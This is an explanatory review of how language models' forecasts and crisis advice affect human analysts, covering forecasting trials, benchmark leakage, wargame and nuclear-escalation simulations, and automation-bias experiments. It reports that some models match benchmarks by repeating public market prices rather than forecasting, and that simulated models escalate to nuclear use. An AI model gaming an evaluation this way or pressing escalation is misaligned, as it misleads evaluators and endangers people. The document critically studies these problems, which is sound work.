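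People with the good adviser made errors 24 percent smaller than the control group's, and people with the deliberately bad adviser made errors 28 percent smaller. The difference between the two advisers was not significant.

To investigate this, the researchers asked both advisers the six questions directly. The table compares those answers with the participants' average errors, measured in standard deviations of the control group's errors after trimming extreme values.

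| Forecast | Good adviser's own answer | Bad adviser's own answer | Control group's error | Error with good adviser | Error with bad adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US transport share index | 6% too low | 13% too high | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Migrants reaching Europe by sea | 20% too high | 471% too high | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Bitcoin hash rate | 49% too low | 57% too high | 1.99 | 2.10 | 1.47 |
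| Commercial flights | 4% too low | 46% too high | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| AI papers posted in a month | 55% too low | 322% too high | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Roubles per dollar | 15% too low | 70% too high | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Average | | | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |

The question about Bitcoin's hash rate, a measure of the computing power behind Bitcoin, distorts the averages. Many participants seem to have confused the hash rate with Bitcoin's price in dollars, which is far smaller. The median forecast from people with the bad adviser was five orders of magnitude higher than the others, which happened to bring it closer to the truth. Without this question, the good adviser reduced errors by 41 percent and the bad one by 29 percent, a significant difference. However, the researchers decided to drop the question only after seeing the data, so this reading is plausible but unconfirmed.

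Even then, the model that gave bad forecasts helped people. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that discussing numbers and uncertainty with a capable model makes people think harder, whatever the quality of its forecasts. A simpler explanation is that most people have no idea how many AI papers appear in a month, so an answer four times too high is useful to someone whose own guess would have been a hundred times too high. The raw data contained such wild guesses, and on some questions the groups' averages differed by up to three orders of magnitude before trimming.

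If that explanation is right, much of the gain wouldn't carry over to intelligence analysis. An analyst who has covered a strait for years already knows the rough scale of events there. When the answer is a probability between 0 and 1, there are also no errors of several orders of magnitude for an adviser to correct, and an overconfident adviser could do real damage.

Copying can't fully explain the results either. People with the bad adviser forecast the number of flights almost perfectly, although its own answer was 46 percent too high. They may have corrected its answer, or it may have given them different numbers, since the model's replies vary and people phrase their questions differently.

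The control group also limits the result. Nobody in the trial worked without a chatbot, so the 24 and 28 percent measure the advantage of a strong model that forecasts over a weak one that doesn't. The researchers gave everyone a chatbot so that all three groups would engage with the task, and they thought the weak one was no better than what people could already get free. They acknowledge that their data can't rule out that people forecast less accurately with an adviser than with no model, though they think this is unlikely. The control group's model also differed from the others in both its strength and whether it gave numerical forecasts. A fourth group using GPT-4-Turbo with the instruction not to forecast would have separated the two effects.

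The advice helped more skilled and less skilled forecasters equally, whereas weaker workers gained most in several trials in other professions. However, the researchers had only a short test to sort the forecasters by skill.

A newer trial used live questions with yes-or-no outcomes. Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, recruited 78 students and other adults in Berkeley, California, for the main study. They worked in teams of three. Twelve teams had no model, and 14 each used one of four models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro. Each team discussed ten questions from the prediction market Polymarket, and each member entered a separate forecast. The table gives Brier scores, with one participant excluded.

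| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| People without a model (35) | 0.147 |
| People who mostly adopted the model's answer (24) | 0.104 |
| People who used the model to check a guess they had already made (9) | 0.317 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the model (9) | 0.038 |
| The models alone, on average | 0.055 |
| Polymarket's prices | 0.035 |

Ming emphasises the differences between the three styles of use, but the average matters at least as much to an agency. By a rough calculation from the published figures, people with a model scored an average of (24 × 0.104 + 9 × 0.317 + 9 × 0.038) / 42 = 0.136. This is only slightly better than the 0.147 of people without one, even though the models alone scored 0.055. The nine people who used the model to check a guess did worse than they would have by answering 50 percent every time, and their scores cancelled out most of everyone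 else's gains.

These results call for a lot of caution. Ming sorted people into styles afterwards, based on how they had worked, so the styles may reflect the people themselves more than the model's help. The nine best users scored higher on tests of curiosity, intellectual humility and seeing other people's perspectives. The forecasting scores also vary surprisingly little. The 95 percent interval for people without a model runs only from 0.144 to 0.150, although their teams answered different random sets of ten questions, some of which must have been harder than others. Ming calls the study a pilot and is preparing a larger one.

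In a side experiment that bears on the bad adviser, Ming gave another 30 people a model that asked questions but withheld answers. Those who would probably have copied an answer scored 0.149, no better than people without a model. For this group at least, talking with the model didn't help by itself, and the benefit seems to have come from the model's numerical answers.

Neither trial tested intelligence analysts or the systems that matched the Pros in 2026. Anyone who copied those systems' forecasts would do very well on this sort of question, and a person's own changes would be worth making only if they were right more often than wrong.

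### Combining a person's forecast with a model's

An agency could record the analyst's and the model's forecasts separately and then average them. If an analyst gives a 0.6 chance that a strait will close and a model gives 0.8, the average is 0.7. If the strait closes, the average was more accurate than the analyst's forecast but less accurate than the model's.

| Forecast | Probability | Brier score |
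|---|---|---|
| Analyst | 0.6 | 0.16 |
| Model | 0.8 | 0.04 |
| Average of the two | 0.7 | 0.09 |

The analyst alone scores 0.16, the model alone 0.04, and the two together 0.09, where lower is better. The combined forecast is therefore better than the analyst's but worse than the model's, so anyone who claims that a combination improves accuracy has to state what it was compared with.

Over many questions, the average of an analyst's and a model's forecasts can score better than either one. On each question, the average's Brier score equals the mean of the two scores minus the square of half the distance between the forecasts, here 0.10 − 0.01 = 0.09. Suppose two events occur, and the analyst gave them 0.9 and 0.5 while the model gave them 0.5 and 0.9. The analyst and the model each have a mean score of 0.13, but the average forecast is 0.7 both times and scores 0.09. Combining forecasts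 works best when the analyst and the model are about equally accurate and make different mistakes.

Shapley values, a method from game theory, divide the improvement among the contributors by adding them in every possible order and averaging each one's effect on the score. The calculation needs a starting point, such as a forecast of 0.5, which scores 0.25. The combined forecast scores 0.09, so the gain to divide is 0.16.

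| Order | Analyst adds | Model adds |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst first, then model | 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09 | 0.16 − 0.09 = 0.07 |
| Model first, then analyst | 0.04 − 0.09 = −0.05 | 0.25 − 0.04 = 0.21 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.02 | 0.14 |

The shares add up to 0.16, with seven eighths going to the model. The analyst gets a little credit for being on the right side of 0.5, but loses most of it because the analyst's forecast pulled the model's down.

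The split depends on the starting forecast. If straits like this one close in 30 percent of such crises, 0.3 might be a fairer start than 0.5. A forecast of 0.3 scores 0.49, which makes the gain to divide 0.40. The analyst's share then rises from 0.02 to 0.14, or about a third of the total, even though neither the analyst's forecast nor the model's has changed. Anyone who publishes Shapley values should therefore choose the starting forecast before the outcome is known and explain the choice.

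Shapley values also differ from the model's effect. Without the model, the agency would have used the analyst's 0.6 and scored 0.16. With it, the agency scored 0.09, so the model improved the score by 0.07, half its Shapley value. Shapley values are useful for dividing credit between a person and a model over hundreds of questions, but they don't measure how much the model changed the agency's score. The calculation also requires the analyst to record the 0.6 before seeing the model's answer, because otherwise the 0.6 would already reflect some of the model's influence.

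There is good evidence that pooling several bots helps, up to a point. In the spring 2026 tournament, the best bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pros, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Very large teams did worse because they included weak bots. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

The members of a group also have to differ from one another. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025), three different models became significantly more accurate after reviewing each other's forecasts, but copies of one model did not improve.

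Analysts who all consult the same model may lose some of this benefit. In an invented example, three analysts put the chance of closure at 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, and the strait closes. Their individual scores average 0.22, and the average of their forecasts, 0.6, scores 0.16. If all three consult a model that answers 0.5 and move halfway towards it, their forecasts become 0.4, 0.55 and 0.7. Their individual scores then improve slightly, to an average of 0.218, but the agency's combined forecast falls to 0.55 and its score worsens to 0.20.

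Something similar may have happened with the bad adviser. Without the hash-rate question, people who used this adviser made smaller individual errors than the control group (0.47 against 0.67), but the error of their median forecast was almost twice that of the control group's median (0.28 against 0.15). Taking a median tends to cancel out separate mistakes, but not mistakes that everyone takes from the same adviser. The pattern reverses when the hash-rate question is included, so Schoenegger and colleagues conclude only that advice doesn't consistently damage the crowd's accuracy. An agency that gives every analyst the same model should still score both the pooled forecast and the individual ones.

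### Leaked answers and copied crowds

Testing a model on questions whose outcomes are already known is quick, but as with replays of old crises, the model may know the answers from its training text or find them in a search that returns a later article. In one such test, a system called AIA Forecaster scored 0.108 against the superforecasters' 0.111. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review by Metaculus, notes that the system's developers found leaks in 1.65 percent of search results. Even that small share could still matter, because the scores differ by only 0.003. The developers also tried the system on 64 live markets, too few to distinguish its accuracy from the market's. ForecastBench and the Metaculus tournaments avoid leaks by asking only about the future.

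Live questions have a different weakness, because other people's forecasts are often public. A model that finds the current odds on a prediction market and repeats them will match the crowd without any forecasting skill, as *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) explains. The paper recommends measuring how far a system beats the crowd.

On ForecastBench's main leaderboard, each market question comes with the market's price from ten days before the forecast is due. The superforecasters saw such prices too. Dominus compared 527 entries with those prices. On his index, repeating the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. ForecastBench's own basic models scored 68.1 when they saw the price and 51.5 when they didn't, barely above the 50 they would get for always answering 50 percent. Of the 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market. After a correction for running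 so many tests, none did significantly better, and the Cassi system and the superforecasters came closest to doing so.

A close match with the market doesn't prove that a model copied it, since two good forecasters should often agree, but it does affect how useful the model is to someone who can already see the market. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, a 2026 preprint from the forecasting company Vaticinus, reports that models have grown larger over two years without adding more information to a liquid market's price, while superforecasters added far more. However, the superforecaster result comes from a single round of questions.

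Copied forecasts cause two problems for an intelligence agency. First, if a model moves an analyst from 0.5 to 0.7 by repeating the odds on a betting site, the analyst has followed a crowd and could have done so without a model. Second, there is no crowd to copy on secret questions. The score of 51.5 understates how well models would do on such questions, because those basic models had no search tools, and the bots that matched the Pros couldn't see the Pros' forecasts. Still, an agency should test its model on questions that no public site has asked.

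### How far tournament questions resemble intelligence questions

"Will the state close the strait by March 31?" would suit a tournament because it has a deadline, everyone will know the answer, and someone has already decided that it is worth asking. Typical Metaculus questions from spring 2026 were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file to sell shares by mid-March. About half of ForecastBench's market questions are priced within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, so the crowd considers them nearly settled.

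Many of the questions officials ask are unlike tournament questions. For *Applying AI to Strategic Warning*, Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy (2025) interviewed people in government, industry and universities about forecasting wars, coups and similar shocks. They describe two main obstacles: these events are rare and poorly recorded, which leaves little to learn from, and they often depend on a few leaders whose intentions may be secret, impulsive or deliberately misleading. Some of the people they interviewed also thought that warning is more about noticing that the situation has changed than predicting when or where something will happen. A tournament can't test that, because its organisers have already noticed the change when they write the question.

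Their report concluded in April 2025 that no AI system could reliably predict geopolitical flashpoints, and that models should give analysts data points instead of finished intelligence. Forecasting results from 2026 have made some of that pessimism outdated, but such predictions are still hard to test. If an event has a 2 percent chance of happening in each country each year, an agency watching 50 countries would expect to see it about once a year.

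Officials also want to know what would happen if they acted. They might ask a conditional question such as "If we send escorts, will the state back down?" Some of the judgments in the Canadian intelligence reports are also conditional. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute tested models on conditional questions about a year before his November 2026 article, and the models did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The experts he spoke to thought models had since improved but were still behind superforecasters.

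Conditional forecasts can mislead even when they are accurate. States may back down more often after escorts arrive only because officials send escorts to the crises that look easiest to win. An official needs to know what the escorts themselves change, but history can't be rerun to find out. The institute is therefore testing models on *Freeciv*, a computer game about building civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to see what follows from each choice.

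The tournaments may also make both people and models look more accurate than they are, because most of the questions are about things that change slowly. Metaculus tells its own bots that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo, which is sound advice for most questions but doesn't prepare them for surprises. Alexander reports that in summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, that year. He lists this among many forecasts that underestimated AI. One such miss proves little, since events with a 5 percent chance do happen, but here the people and the models both gave the event a low probability. If an analyst and a model both expect little change, averaging their forecasts won't produce a warning.

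## What wargames and crisis simulations can measure

Forecasting tournaments need many events with known outcomes, but some of the events officials worry about most, such as a nuclear exchange, have never happened. Researchers and armed forces use wargames to study how people make decisions in such crises. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) uses the term for any realistic game in which at least one person makes decisions. The players might act as ministers during a crisis over a strait. They read a briefing, decide what to do, learn what happened as a result, and decide again. In a quantitative game, they choose from a fixed list of moves, and rules determine the consequences. In a qualitative game, they can propose anything, and a moderator decides what happens.

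A researcher can put 40 teams through the same invented crisis and give only half of them advice from a language model. The difference between the two halves' decisions measures the model's influence. The Cuban missile crisis doesn't allow this comparison because it happened only once, with one set of leaders.

Most of the published work replaces the human players with models, which is cheaper. Hogan and Brennen point out that a game with no human players is, strictly speaking, a simulation. Like a model's solo forecasting score, its results describe the model and don't show what an official would do after reading the model's advice.

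### Models in place of the players

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early and much-cited simulation. In each run, eight invented nations, all played by the same model, interacted for 14 simulated days. Each day, each nation could take up to three actions besides sending messages. The 27 possible actions ranged from trade negotiations to nuclear attack. A separate model, GPT-3.5, described the consequences. The researchers tested five models from three starting situations, one without any initial conflict, and ran each combination ten times. They scored every action on a scale from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use.

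All five models escalated at first, and none significantly de-escalated over the 14 days. In some runs, escalation rose by more than 50 percent in a single turn. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons, while GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat used them in about 0.1 to 0.2 percent of their actions. A version of GPT-4 without the usual training in following instructions and avoiding harm used them in about 7 percent of its actions.

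The simulation had no human comparison group. Rivera and colleagues mention that people in similar wargames tended to be more cautious, but those people played different games, so the simulation can't show how much more the models escalated than people would have.

In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues compared human teams with teams simulated by language models in the same wargame. They recruited 214 people with backgrounds in government, the military, intelligence or academic research and put them in 48 teams. Each team advised the US president during a fictional crisis in the Taiwan Strait, where many small Chinese militia vessels confronted an American carrier group. By the second of the game's two moves, a new American AI-enabled weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each simulated whole teams, including the discussions between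 players.

The researchers compared how often the experts and the models chose each of 21 actions. They found no statistically significant difference on 16 actions for GPT-3.5, 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. These counts probably overstate the agreement, because 48 teams are too few to detect anything but large differences. The counts also give every action equal weight. GPT-3.5 differed significantly from the experts on the fewest actions, but it was more likely than the other two models to fire on Chinese vessels.

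Other differences were clearer. All three models were more likely than the experts to favour holding fire unless fired upon, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more likely to use the AI weapon for automated targeting. The simulated players made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when the researchers told the models that players had to reach agreement through argument. Describing every player as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath did not significantly change the decisions.

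That last result may depend on how researchers describe the players. Hogan and Brennen simulated a dispute between two countries and gave each leader either a "dove" or a "hawk" persona. Armed conflict broke out in 1 of 20 runs with two doves, 4 of 20 with one of each, and 14 of 20 with two hawks. But these personas set goals. A hawk had to pursue the country's aims even if that meant starting a war. A model may follow an instruction to pursue a goal more readily than a description of someone's character, so an agency couldn't assume from this result that simulated players could substitute for its own cautious and bold officers.

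### Whether simple changes remove the problem

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) replied to Rivera and colleagues that users can reduce escalation without technical skill. They rebuilt the eight-nation game with a small model, Mistral-7B, and ran only the scenario that begins without a conflict. They changed either the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, or fewer than 50 words of its instructions.

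| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Instructions summarising research on escalation | | 8% |
| Instructions to weigh objectives against unintended reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instructions to think about de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. Their results show that a model's tendency to escalate isn't fixed. But it isn't surprising that a model escalates less when told to consider de-escalation. The game also doesn't measure whether a nation achieved its aims, so a nation that gave way to every threat would score very well. And if 50 words of instructions can cut escalation by half, careless instructions might raise it.

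### Nuclear crises with newer models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

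GPT-5.2 seemed to play very differently under a deadline. It lost all four of its games without a deadline and won six of its eight games with one. Its median peak escalation level rose from 175 to 900 on a scale that ends at 1,000, all-out nuclear war. Payne acknowledges that each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, so something else in those scenarios may have caused part of the change. Random accidents also affected the results by sometimes replacing a chosen action with a more extreme one. GPT-5.2 reached 1,000 twice, both times because an accident replaced a lower choice.

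Payne takes the results as evidence that the taboo against nuclear weapons hardly restrains these models, but they may have escalated simply to win. Under the game's rules, the side that takes the more escalatory action each turn gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a side that gains enough territory wins. Escalation also wears down both sides' forces, but a side that concedes loses territory almost by definition. Human players might have done the same, and without a human comparison group, nobody can tell whether 95 percent is high for this game.

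*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used single questions instead of a game. It put 151 scenarios to eight models, including GPT-5.2, and asked every version of each question five times. On the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 percent of its answers, but models threatened to use them in 8 to 22 percent.

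Part of the gap between 2 percent and 95 percent is arithmetic. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two sides made about 32 decisions per game. If each decision had a 1.9 percent chance of nuclear use, the highest rate for any model in the benchmark, and the decisions were independent, then

1 − 0.981³² ≈ 0.46

and nearly half the games would include nuclear use. The rules, the pressure of a losing position and the opponent's moves could account for the rest. An agency that tested a model with single questions could therefore badly underestimate how often its advice would turn extreme over a long crisis.

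### What still holds for current models

Newer models have replaced most of those in these studies, so the exact rates are mainly of historical interest, especially those from the eight-nation and Taiwan Strait simulations, whose models date from 2023 and 2024. The stilted discussions have probably improved, since Lamparth and colleagues found them better with GPT-4 than with GPT-3.5.

Models' answers have remained inconsistent across repeated runs. In the 2026 benchmark, all five runs of an escalation question produced the same answer only 43 percent of the time. For 24 percent of the questions, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The answers also depended on which country the model was advising. Models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 percent of answers for North Korea and 10 percent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution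 that some of this difference may reflect the countries' real doctrines rather than bias.

Later models also escalate in longer games. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) ran a game in which AI players led two nuclear-armed countries with a long border dispute, and they say the source of the escalation is still unknown. It could be the model's training, the scenario, the list of actions or the rules. Researchers could separate these possible causes by changing one at a time, as Elbaum and Panter did with temperature.

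Qualitative games have a further problem when a model is both player and moderator. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, points out that the model's language then determines both what an actor attempts and what happens as a result. If the model's output reflects a false assumption that threats make opponents back down, it will make threats as a player and report as moderator that they worked. Matlin argues that no such game should inform planning or policy without a safety case that outsiders can audit, and that for now these games should be used to stress-test models that influence decisions. An intelligence agency could use simulations this way to find out when a model's advice becomes erratic, before any analyst sees it. It would need human players to learn what analysts do with the advice. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, a 2026 paper on conflict games between models, likewise calls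 such experiments a complement to research with human subjects, not a replacement for it.

### People who decide with advice

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports the largest experiment with people, in which 9,000 adults in nine countries had to identify aircraft as belonging to their own military or an enemy's. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) used the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier sample.

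Participants learned to tell the aircraft apart by the wings and tail, and practised five times. They then had either seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In some rounds, they received no advice. In the others, they received advice after their first answer and could keep the answer or change it. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. They randomly chose the adviser, its description and whether its advice was right.

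The experiment measured how people react to a short, labeled recommendation. It didn't use a language model, and the advice didn't depend on any real algorithm's skill. Scoring was simple because the researchers knew the identity of each aircraft.

In the nine-country sample, people with the least experience of AI were slightly more likely to reject its advice. Those with a little more knowledge showed more automation bias, accepting advice that other evidence should have overruled, and this tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A trial that recruited only AI enthusiasts or only novices could therefore give a misleading result for a whole agency.

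Kahn and colleagues report that cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials and the public did so in 9.0 percent, while both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials. They conclude that people distrust good advice much more often than they accept bad advice.

The second conclusion looks doubtful. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But their 516 cadet trials are about as many as all the easier rounds with AI advice:

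236 cadets × 5 easier rounds × 0.44 with AI advice ≈ 519

So the count seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet. If so, a cadet who identified an aircraft correctly and kept that answer after the AI agreed would count as rejecting correct advice. That would greatly inflate the 45 percent figure.

It also means the 3.9 and 9.0 percent are shares of trials with good and bad advice combined. A separate analysis, limited to trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between participants, gives 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public, so cadets were still less than half as likely to follow wrong advice.

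Military training may not explain the difference between the cadets and the public. The cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point, and they took part in 2025, three years after the public. They were also much better at the task, with 77 percent correct in practice against 52 percent for the public, which is barely better than guessing. People who are guessing have good reason to listen to an adviser. The adjusted analysis accounts for practice scores, but five practice rounds measure skill only roughly.

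The comparisons between advisers are more trustworthy because the researchers randomised them. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told the adviser had been extensively tested as when told it was still in testing. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst made no clear difference. The testing result suggests that how an agency describes a tool to analysts may affect their judgments, whatever the tool's real accuracy. But recognising a wing shape in seconds is a different task from assessing conflicting reports over a week, and a language model can also argue for its answer.

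### The US Air Force's DASH experiments

In 2025 the US Air Force ran a series of experiments on battle management, such as deciding which aircraft to send against which threat. The series was called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Air University's *Air Force experiments with AI boosts battle management speed accuracy* reports that in the second experiment, software from each of two companies produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, with accuracy on par with people's. Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement* reports that machines made recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as human-only teams.

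In the third experiment, in September 2025, human planners typically took around 19 minutes to draw up courses of action, and 48 percent of their plans were viable and tactically valid. AI systems took less than a minute, and 97 percent of the best system's plans met the same standard, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

Despite the name of the series, these figures compare machines with people. They don't show how human planners' decisions changed when they had a machine's advice. Indian Defense News' *U.S. Air Force Reveals AI Outperformed Human Planners in Advanced Battle Management* (2026) counts tools from six developers, and the 97 percent belongs to the best system, whereas the 48 percent describes people in general. A fairer comparison would use the best human team. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in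 ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) reports that Air Force training doesn't typically cover this kind of scenario, so the planners may have been unusually weak at it.

The Air Force both ran the experiments and announced the results. "Viable" is a judgment, so the result depends on who judged the plans and whether they knew which ones came from a machine. The Air Force calls the tools AI systems, a term that covers much more than language models. TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* suggests that at least some of the tools used generative AI, since hallucinations are false statements that such models invent.

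| Experiment | Adviser | How the decisions were scored | Influence on people measured? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn, 9,000 adults | Preset advice with an "AI" or "human" label; no language model | Against the aircraft's known identity | Yes |
| Kahn and colleagues, 236 cadets | The same | The same | Yes |
| DASH 2 and 3, military planners | AI tools, possibly including language models | By the Air Force's figures for accuracy or viability | Not by the published comparisons |

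None of these experiments measures how a language model's advice changes decisions in a crisis. Jensen and colleagues list such studies as future work. Hogan and Brennen's software could already support one because it lets a person lead a staff of AI assistants with different personas. Researchers could give one group of leaders hawkish assistants and another group dovish ones. If the two groups made different decisions, the advice must have influenced them. This comparison would work even for a crisis with no right answer.

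A game could also trace a model's influence further than most trials do. One group of players could write an intelligence assessment, with or without a model, and another group could read it and decide whether to send escorts. Researchers would then see whether a change in the assessment affected the decision. They would have to keep later events the same for every team, as Lamparth and colleagues did by fixing what happened in the second move. Otherwise, each team's first decision would change the rest of the game, and teams would soon be answering different questions.

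### How many independent results a game provides

Players in a wargame talk to each other, and this makes a game with 200 people much less informative than it looks. If one persuasive player convinces four teammates to send escorts, the researcher records five votes but has learned about one argument. If the intraclass correlation, which measures how alike teammates' answers are, is 0.3, the correction for teams of five is

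1 + (5 − 1) × 0.3 = 2.2

200 / 2.2 ≈ 91

So 200 players in 40 teams provide about as much information as 91 people who decided alone. In the next table, the number of players stays at 200 and the correlation at 0.3, and only the way researchers group the players changes. The last column gives the smallest effect that a trial with two equal groups would have an 80 percent chance of detecting.

| Grouping | Equivalent number of independent people | Smallest detectable effect, in standard deviations |
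|---|---|---|
| 200 people alone | 200 | 0.40 |
| 100 pairs | 154 | 0.45 |
| 40 teams of five | 91 | 0.59 |
| 20 teams of ten | 54 | 0.76 |

Adding players to each team helps very little. With 40 teams and a correlation of 0.3 between teammates, the sample can never be equivalent to more than 133 independent players (40 / 0.3), however large the teams are. To detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations with teams of five, researchers would need about 770 people in 154 teams.

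If each team makes one joint decision, there are only 40 results. Suppose 12 of the 20 teams with a model send escorts, compared with 7 of the 20 without. That is a difference of 25 percentage points, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 5 points fewer to 55 points more. The Taiwan Strait game was also limited by its small number of teams. Its 48 human teams received randomly varied information about the AI weapon's accuracy and its crew's level of training, and neither significantly affected their decisions. With about 24 teams on each side, these comparisons could reliably detect only effects of about 0.8 standard deviations or more, so a moderate effect could easily have been missed.

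Researchers can recover some of the lost information by asking each player for a private judgment before the team talks. If players consult the model individually, 200 players provide almost 200 independent judgments. There are still only 40 joint decisions, but comparing them with the private judgments shows whether discussion strengthens or cancels the model's influence.

Simulations have the same problem, though it is less obvious. Payne's 329 turns come from only 21 games. Jensen and colleagues collected about 380,000 answers, but they treat the scenario as the unit of analysis because answers to the same scenario resemble each other. Running a model a thousand more times on one crisis makes the result for that crisis more precise but gives almost no information about other crises. This limit also applies to trials with people, so a trial in which every team plays the strait scenario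 can't establish how a model affects decisions about a coup.

### Whether players behave as they would in a crisis

Because players know that nobody will die, they might threaten war more freely than a minister would. They might also be more cautious than a minister if their superiors are watching. *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming* (Cohen, 2026) makes a related objection to simulated players, arguing that even a model that perfectly mirrored how people act in a wargame wouldn't capture how strange people are.

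Players know they are in a game, which is a strong objection to reading its results as a forecast. If 60 percent of teams send escorts, the probability that a real government would do so isn't necessarily 60 percent. The objection is weaker against a comparison between randomly assigned groups, because both groups know they are playing. Suppose the game makes every team 20 percentage points more likely to send escorts. If 60 percent of teams with the model and 40 percent of teams without it send them, the real figures might be 40 and 20 percent, but the difference would still be 20 points.

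That only works if the game changes both groups equally, which it may not. A player with nothing at stake may accept a model's suggestion to save effort, while a minister would call three experts first. Or an exhausted minister with ten minutes to decide may rely on the model more than any player did. The game can also hide an effect. If it makes players so aggressive that 95 percent of teams send escorts without any advice, the model can raise that share by at most 5 percentage points.

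Researchers can partly test whether a wargame's results would hold in a real crisis by varying the conditions inside the game. They could randomly give some teams an hour and others ten minutes, or pay some teams according to how well their decisions turn out. If the model shifts decisions by about the same amount each time, a similar effect in a real crisis becomes more plausible. If its effect doubles when time is short, the average from a relaxed game will probably be too low for an emergency. But wargames rarely have enough teams to measure even the average effect well, let alone how it differs between conditions.

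## How a model's answer shifts an analyst's judgment

A wargame needs dozens of teams to detect even a moderate effect of a model's advice. Researchers can learn more from fewer people by asking each person for the same judgment twice. An analyst reads the file on the strait and records a probability, sees the model's answer, and records the probability again.

### Weight on advice

The usual measure of how far the analyst moved is the weight on advice, the share of the distance between the first estimate and the advice that the person covers:

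weight on advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

Suppose the analyst first puts the chance of closure at 40 percent, the model answers 70, and the analyst settles on 55. The weight is (55 − 40) / (70 − 40) = 0.5. An analyst who ignores the model has a weight of 0, and one who adopts its answer has a weight of 1.

The formula fails when the model's estimate matches or nearly matches the analyst's initial one. If both are 40 percent, the formula divides by zero. If the model's estimate is 42 percent and the analyst moves from 40 to 45, the weight is a meaningless 2.5. Researchers can drop such cases, but then they lose the ones in which the model's agreement made an analyst more confident or led the analyst to stop looking for evidence.

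People also change their minds without advice. If analysts who answer the question twice without the model move from 40 percent to 45, then the model accounts for only 10 of the 15 points in the example, and the weight falls to 0.33. A trial therefore needs a control group that answers a second time without seeing the model's answer.

A mean weight can also mislead, because a mean of 0.5 might describe a group in which everyone moves halfway to the model's answer or one in which half the analysts copy it and the other half ignore it. Percentages are also a poor scale for rare events. An analyst who goes from 2 percent to 26 percent after seeing a model's estimate of 50 percent has a weight of 0.5, but the analyst's estimate of the odds has risen seventeenfold. On a scale of log odds, where equal steps represent equally strong evidence, the weight is 0.73.

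A high weight isn't necessarily a fault. If the analyst's errors and the model's are independent and neither leans in one direction, the most accurate final estimate gives the model a weight of

(analyst's error variance) / (analyst's error variance + model's error variance)

When the analyst's error variance is three times the model's, the best weight on the model's answer is 0.75, so an analyst who moves only halfway toward that answer gives it too little weight.

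### Good advice and bad advice

Researchers compare advice with the right answer to find out whether people follow advice when they should. In a hypothetical example, an analyst answers 100 yes-or-no questions before seeing the model's answers.

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst right at first | 50 | 10 |
| Analyst wrong at first | 30 | 10 |

Only 40 of the 100 questions test the analyst's reliance on the model, because the two give the same answer on the other 60. One formal measure of appropriate reliance uses two rates. On 30 questions the analyst is wrong at first and the model is right, and relative AI reliance is the share of these on which the analyst switches to the right answer. On the other 10 the analyst is right at first and the model is wrong, and relative self-reliance is the share of these on which the analyst keeps the right answer. An analyst who always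 follows the model scores 1 on the first rate and 0 on the second, one who never follows it scores 0 and 1, and perfect reliance is a score of 1 on both.

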